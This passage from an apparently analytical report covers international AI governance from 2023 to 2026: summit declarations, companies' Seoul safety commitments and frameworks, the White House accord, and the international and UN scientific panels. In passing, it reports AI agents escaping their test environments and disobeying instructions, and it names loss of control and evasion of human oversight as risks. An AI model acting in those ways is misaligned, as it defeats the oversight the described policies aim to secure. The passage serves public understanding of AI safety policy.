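### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The United States declined to give its reasons for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the US reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance's speech indicated the administration's general attitude. He said he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

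Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. Critics of licensing have also warned of this kind of regulatory capture, and governments should take that risk seriously. But the Paris statement contained no licences or other restrictions, so the risk was a weak reason for refusing to sign.

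Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

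Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, but a Downing Street spokesperson denied this, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was difficult to see what the government disagreed with. Britain's complaint about security fits the text, which covers only civil uses of AI and has nothing on threats to national security. A year later, though, Britain endorsed a declaration in New Delhi with even less on governance and hardly anything on security. Either Britain had lowered its standard by then, or it had refused to sign the earlier declaration partly for reasons it did not state.

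### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of the summits (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). It wanted to move attention from frontier risk to economic growth, social inclusion and practical uses of AI (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India expected more than $200 billion of investment over the following two years. It also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI.

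The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) covers seven subjects, including cheaper access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of successful applications. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments took note of a charter on sharing the basic resources for AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a network to connect scientific institutions.

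A short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the original purpose of the summits. In it, governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools and tests. The declaration does not use the words "safe" or "safety".

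Scientists had a research symposium during the summit week. The declaration describes them as people who could use AI to make discoveries, whereas ministers in Seoul had wanted them to find out how dangerous the models were. Its passage on science concerns their access to computers and their connections with each other.

The counts of signatories differ because some countries joined later. By 21 February, the declaration had 88 endorsements, from 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not yet the other two. The final total is therefore 89 countries and two organisations.

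India had delayed the text by a day to get as many signatures as possible, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran; governments this hostile to each other can agree on a text if it requires nothing difficult of them.

On 20 February Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* reported his words along with a separate US-Indian declaration in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The United States endorsed the summit's joint declaration, released the next day. This was consistent with Kratsios's position because the declaration contains no global governance.

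India may have adjusted the declaration's wording to make it easier for the United States to sign. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that the declaration left out "inclusivity", one of the words the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris, and that a planned "AI Safety Commons" was renamed. Both changes suit American preferences, but it is not publicly known who asked for them.

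### What happened to severe risk

The table compares what governments agreed on severe risks from advanced models. The last column counts "risk" in all its forms, including "risks" and "risk-based". The EU endorsed all five texts.

| Text | Countries | US | China | Severe risk from advanced models | Uses of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control | 18 |
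| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | Nothing specific; a "broad range of risks" | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight; a plan for thresholds | 22 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Nothing; the only risk named is to information integrity | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 | Yes | Yes | Nothing; a mention of "potential security aspects" | 0 |

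A word count is a crude measure, and the Seoul ministers' statement is much longer than the Paris one, but the wording changed in the same direction as the count. Governments dropped references to weapons, loss of control and thresholds between Seoul and Paris, and also dropped their praise for earlier safety work between Paris and New Delhi.

The Bletchley Declaration is still the only summit text on severe risk that both the United States and China have endorsed. Each has since been missing from at least one text. They next endorsed the same text in New Delhi, but it did not address severe risk.

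France and India, which had set the agenda, are a likelier explanation for the change in Paris than the Trump administration. The statement already had nothing on severe risk when EU states approved it on 6 February 2025, and Vance did not speak until the 11th. The United States may have pressed for changes during the negotiations, but if so, it still refused to sign the result. American influence could explain more of the softening in New Delhi, where the United States did sign.

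### A retreat from safety, or a correction?

Critics thought the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). On this view, governments gave up the only forum they had created for the most capable models just as those models were becoming more dangerous. They had also let their own plan for thresholds lapse without saying why.

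Others see the shift as a correction. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and many of their citizens can't yet use AI in their own language or afford the computing power to build anything with it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued in Paris that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" while most developing nations were "left out in the cold", according to the United Nations. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, credit the New Delhi summit with making the spread of AI and its effect on development legitimate goals for global cooperation, and don't accept that these goals should wait until after the questions of safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) also welcomed the move away from "theoretical hazards".

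*The Batch* is a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches people to build AI systems, so its readers have reason to prefer a focus on AI's benefits.

The number of African countries that endorsed the summit declaration rose from three at Bletchley to twelve in New Delhi. A forum that wants these countries' support has to address their needs, and a health ministry without reliable electricity will not send its best people to a meeting about thresholds. Some of the subjects added in Paris, such as jobs and market concentration, are also AI risks.

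But adding these subjects did not require deleting severe risk. The Seoul ministerial statement had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity together, and India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda endorsed it. Countries without a frontier developer are also exposed to an AI-assisted epidemic or a runaway agent, and can do less to prevent one. Smaller countries in Seoul may have merely accepted what the hosts had drafted, but the same could be said of New Delhi, so neither list of signatures is good evidence of what most countries want.

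I think the agenda needed widening, but saying nothing about severe risk was a step backward. Brookings found that safety was still part of the discussions in New Delhi, though governments made no commitments on it.

### Three claims of success

Velasco and colleagues credited the series with filling a role that no other forum did, meeting regularly without a formal structure, and getting governments and companies to act. They were well informed, since organisers of earlier summits took part in their workshop, but they were not detached. Henry de Zoete, one of the lead authors, had advised the British government on AI when it hosted Bletchley, and two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

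The claim that the summits had a distinct role was correct when it was made. The UN, the G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) all worked on AI in general, and no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. Velasco and colleagues advised the organisers to keep that focus and warned that it could drift, as it did in Paris and New Delhi. By September 2026 the UN Security Council was discussing loss of control over AI, and Britain, which had started the summit series, was planning to take the subject to the G20.

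The summits have become less frequent. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris almost nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow in June 2027, about 16 months after New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues had recommended a summit every year, with smaller meetings in between. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI models can do roughly doubled between Bletchley and Seoul. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow more than 20-fold between New Delhi and Geneva.

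Velasco and colleagues also thought that regular meetings hold people to account, because promises made at one summit fall due at the next. Their example was the companies' promise in Seoul to present their safety frameworks in Paris. Governments had set themselves the same deadline for proposals on thresholds, but nothing in the Paris statement suggests that anyone followed up. The summits have no staff to check whether deadlines are met, and deadlines don't work without such checks.

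The best-supported claim about the summits is that they led to action. The United States, Japan and Singapore set up testing institutes after Britain announced its own, and it is hard to believe they would all have done so within months without Bletchley. Bengio's report exists because governments at the summit asked for it. The effect on companies is less certain. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, several weeks before Bletchley, although Britain was already pressing companies for such policies as part of its preparations for the summit.

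These actions mostly gave governments better information about AI, but did not oblige any developer to do anything. Britain is the clearest example. In July 2025, 20 months after the Bletchley summit, Twycross was still writing of the government's "ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

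## The safety promises companies made, and whether they kept them

AI companies have made voluntary safety promises to governments four times: to the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, in New Delhi in February 2026, and to the White House again in September 2026. California and the European Union have made parts of the Seoul promises compulsory.

### The White House commitments of 2023

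In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks, report what their models could and couldn't do, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

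*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored a point when its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

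A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had been a signatory for only five months. A point doesn't prove much either, because the company might have done the same thing without promising it. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than compliance. This is also a flaw in the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them, so the public can't tell a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say how from one that protects them badly.

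### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu AI (China). Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never joined.

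The signatories repeated the eight White House commitments in shortened form and added a deadline. Each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
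2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and check whether a model has reached them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, don't develop or release the model at all.
5. Keep investing in better ways to do all of this.
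6. Give named roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the people who carry it out.
7. Report publicly on progress, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more with governments "as appropriate".
8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks and checking that the company follows its framework.

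The second and fourth clauses matter most. Under them, a company has to stop only if it judges that no available safeguard is good enough, though they are easy to misread as a promise to stop at a threshold. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and then finds that its new model can. It may still release the model if it judges that its filters will block such requests well enough. Each company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and rates the safeguards, so a careful company and a lax one could release the same model and both claim to have kept the promise.

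The last clause is weaker still. A company that lets no outsider near its models can comply by saying so.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing them, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers all 20 signatories, still listed twelve that December.

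| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

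Ten of the original sixteen companies kept the promise to publish. The deadline seems to have prompted only companies that already intended to publish, since none of those that missed it published in the following nine months. Inflection's failure to publish matters little, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff before the Seoul summit. The failures of all three Chinese signatories and of Mistral, Europe's leading developer, matter more.

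xAI met the deadline in form only. On the day the Paris summit opened it published a draft that applied to unspecified future models, and it promised a final version within three months. The final version took six. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the companies against every part of the promise and found that most had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. This is compatible with METR's count, because METR was asking whether a framework existed and the Midas Project was asking whether it contained what the company had promised.

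### What the frameworks contain and lack

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) also compares the contents of the twelve frameworks. The table lists some of its counts alongside the Seoul clauses they relate to.

| Element | Seoul clause | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 1 | 7 |
| Set times for testing | 1 | 9 |
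| Capability thresholds | 2 | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 3 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 4 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 8 |

Only six companies had thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that measure, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published the core of what they promised. Cohere's framework had no thresholds and no conditions for halting release or development. The frameworks most often covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

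Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded the same twelve documents more harshly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scoring criteria account for some of the low scores. SaferAI researchers helped to develop them, and airlines have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, meaning who makes decisions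 and who checks them, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Most described safeguards against loss of control as research still to be done, which looks worse now that agents have escaped their test environments. Most also said only that they "may consider", or used similar phrases, for drastic steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it kept its promise.

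### From promise to action: one threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's use of its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the best-documented case of a company acting on its own framework. The version in force in May 2025 required stronger safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use such weapons.

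Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, the company ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model had reached the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Separate programs screened conversations and blocked help with weapons, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers made the model's weights harder to steal.

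In this case, a published rule led Anthropic to take a costly precaution on uncertain evidence, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. The Seoul promise may not be the reason, since Anthropic's first framework came before it. About a week before the release, the company also made the rule easier to meet by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

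The case tested the requirement to add safeguards, but not the promise to stop if safeguards fail. The closest example of a company stopping came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI did not publicly tie the decision to a threshold in its framework, so the halt is better evidence that a company can stop than that its framework will make it stop.

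### Promises that changed

The Seoul signatories allowed themselves to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained why in public. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

The largest change came in Version 3.0, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. This is company A's reasoning in the racing table, used here by the company with the highest-scoring framework. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but it abandoned part of the commitment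 in the fourth clause.

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right in its framework to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against what rivals do, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes a safeguard, others may do the same in response, without any of them breaking its framework.

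Some revisions went the other way. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, added thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published safety details only weeks later, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The seventh clause, the promise to be open, sets no time limit, so both sides could find support in the text.

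### New Delhi and the White House accord

In New Delhi, Indian and foreign AI companies made two new promises: to test models in more languages and cultural settings, and to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. Both could be useful, especially to countries without their own AI developers, but neither concerns severe risk or adds to the Seoul promises. After the summit, Partnership on AI said in *Building Momentum* that it would track what became of the promises made at all four summits. Large AI companies helped found the organisation, so an outsider should check its conclusions.

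The escape of AI agents in 2026 led companies to include safety in their promises again. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers at length. Each company will put controls on its models, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

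| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 16, later 20, from several countries | 6, all American |
| **Risks** | Severe risks, which each company defines | Areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats; models that hack into systems |
| **Thresholds** | Each company sets its own | None |
| **If safeguards fail** | Do not develop or release the model | Fix the problem |
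| **Outside scrutiny** | Explain whether there is any | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| **Internal oversight** | Assign roles and resources | A checking team and a board committee |
| **Publication** | A framework and public updates | None in the four layers |
| **Penalty** | None | None |

The accord is strongest on governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks furthest behind best practice. A compulsory outside auditor is also a clear advance on "if at all". But the auditor only assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a weak filter and it works as designed, the auditor can truthfully approve it. A stricter audit would check the controls against the thresholds in the company's Seoul framework, which all six signatories have published, but the accord doesn't require this.

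Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

The administration has followed up more closely than the summit hosts did. It set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and named it the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December it agreed dates with the six companies, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor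 model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a first compliance review by the board committee.

Unlike most of the 2023 commitments, this one can be checked, because a journalist can find out in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline, and the companies haven't promised to publish the findings.

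Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. American stockbrokers already have their own self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine its members and expel them. It has that power because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, companies could leave an AI body if they disliked its rulings.

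### Do promises delay laws or prepare them?

Critics say voluntary promises let governments put off legislating. A minister who can point to a signed agreement faces less pressure to pass a bill, and a company can offer its promise instead of accepting a law. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government.

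The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that after the 2026 accord David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Both men backed the accord, and a legislator could cite either of them.

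It is hard to show that the promises caused the delay. Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes federal legislation, so a bill would probably have failed even without the promises. California legislated despite the same promises. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later.

The reply to the critics is that lawmakers needed something to copy. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them. There is good evidence that lawmakers did copy the companies' frameworks. METR sets passages from them beside matching clauses in the EU code and SB 53, and both cover thresholds, security, safeguards and testing. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, which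 makes the central Seoul promise a legal duty, even for companies that never signed in Seoul. Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline and had not published a framework, signed the EU code in 2025 and so agreed to give one to EU regulators.

However, the template for these laws came more from the companies' own frameworks than from the summit, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before it. California's lawmakers also copied a weakness from the frameworks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so it can limit its exposure to fines by promising less. Writing "we may consider delaying release" carries almost no legal risk, unlike writing "we will not release the model". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

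The EU code addresses part of this problem. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company can't comply just by using the word "severe". The EU's maximum penalties are also much larger than California's. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money in September 2026.

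Some critics would rather rely on the courts. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants strong legal liability as well as regulation, so that developers pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco, under California's computer-fraud law, over the break-in at Hugging Face. A court can award damages regardless of what the company promised, but only after someone has suffered harm, and nobody could collect enough to make up for an epidemic.

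The signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress codifies them, it could avoid California's mistake by having someone other than the company set the thresholds and by requiring auditors to report to the government as well as the board.

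## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

To write danger thresholds into law, legislators need to know what AI models can do and which safeguards work. Thousands of papers address those questions, and many contradict each other. Experts now review this research for governments through the *International AI Safety Report* and a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

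### How an assessment helps a minister

In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared two findings on whether AI is costing people their jobs. In American research, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister who saw only one of these studies could easily choose the wrong policy. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions.

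For an assessment, experts collect the studies on a question and judge how far to trust each one. They write down what most of them accept, where they disagree, and what nobody knows yet, and other experts check the draft. A minister then gets a few pages that don't depend on any single scientist or company. The experts' judgement can still be wrong. For example, the American figure covers only workers in their early twenties, so age may explain some of the gap that the panel attributed to institutions.

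### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues describe the procedure for the February 2026 edition:

1. A team of more than 30 writes the drafts. Bengio leads it as chair, with two lead writers and three chapter leads.
2. Specialists in each subject review the early drafts.
3. The team puts the chapters together and sends the whole text to advisers nominated by governments, to senior researchers such as Hinton and Russell, and to companies and civil society groups.
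4. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".
5. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result.

Governments take part in the third step. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one adviser, who may give only technical feedback. An adviser can point out that the writers have misread a study but can't strike out a sentence because her government dislikes it. Taking part doesn't commit a government to the findings, so "backing" the report means much less than endorsing a summit declaration.

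Britain is more involved than the other governments because its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) runs the secretariat with Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 draft, but no Chinese developer did.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio explained why in July 2026, when he presented the UN panel's report, which follows the same rule. According to a UN transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences and said that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". The rule also makes it easier for governments as different as China's and Britain's to nominate advisers, since neither risks appearing to support the other's policies.

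This leaves a minister with extra work, because she can learn from the report that pre-release tests have become less reliable, but not whether she should delay releases. In Pielke's terms, the writers are mostly science arbiters, who answer factual questions. They come closer to being honest brokers in the 50 pages on risk management, where they go through the available safeguards and the evidence for each.

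### Three editions and the American withdrawal

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the report in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

| Edition | Next summit | Countries that nominated an adviser | United States among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 30 | Yes |
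| First, January 2025 | Paris | 30 | Yes |
| Second, February 2026 | New Delhi | 29 | No |

The 30 countries behind the first full edition were the 28 that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. That edition came out nine days after Trump took office, so its American adviser was a holdover from the Biden administration. The 2026 edition lists the same countries except the United States. Time reported that the US had declined to back the new edition, and Bengio confirmed this.

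The US withdrawal did little scientific harm to the report. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped to write the 2026 edition, and the leading American companies reviewed it. The political loss is greater, because the United States has more frontier developers under its jurisdiction than any other country and no longer nominates an adviser, while China still does.

The team finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on several hard tests of reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about it. In October and November 2025, the team published two short updates between editions, one on capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the other on safeguards and risk management.

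The second edition's main findings included these:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. They still failed at some simple things, such as counting the objects in a picture.
- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people did.
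- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI to help with cyberattacks.
- Most of what companies did to manage risk was still voluntary.

The evidence on biological weapons was thin, and the International AI Safety Report worded its finding accordingly. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A careless summary could say that AI helps novices build weapons, or that nobody has shown it does. Either version would leave a minister unaware that companies had tried to rule out the risk and failed.

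The International AI Safety Report was just as cautious about the future. It said that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI accelerates AI research. Such a wide range is hard to plan around, so the 2026 edition also drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's capabilities, so a minister should probably prepare for the faster scenarios even if they seem less likely.

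### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created the panel and gave it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. Their remit excludes military uses of AI.

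About 2,600 people applied to the UN's open call for members, according to the Inquirer. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 members, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest.

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the US delegate calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. China, Russia and America's main allies voted in favour, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee,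 whom it linked to a state-owned bank, and it could not reject him without opposing the other 39 nominees.

Two Americans are on the panel, although their government voted against it. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

### What the panel found

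The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half. The report covers seven subjects, from the economy to children's safety.

The UN scientific panel found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents breaking them is growing. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

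Its findings on language are the furthest from what leading AI companies usually discuss. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient was given intravenous insecticides. This finding may be more useful to a health minister in Addis Ababa than anything on loss of control.

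Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. But according to the printed disclaimer, the report reflects a broad consensus, and no member is expected to endorse every point. The report doesn't give a count of dissenters, so readers can't tell how many members doubted a particular claim.

The panel did not keep strictly to its rule against recommendations either. In its chapter on democracy, it wrote that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems. It also called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both statements are policy judgements, though many scientists would agree with them, and the second favours the UN, which appointed the panel.

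By mid-November the panel had begun publishing thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Its members were also due to attend the UN's AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, for which the organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The panel must present its annual report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York in May 2027.

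### The climate panel's bargain with governments

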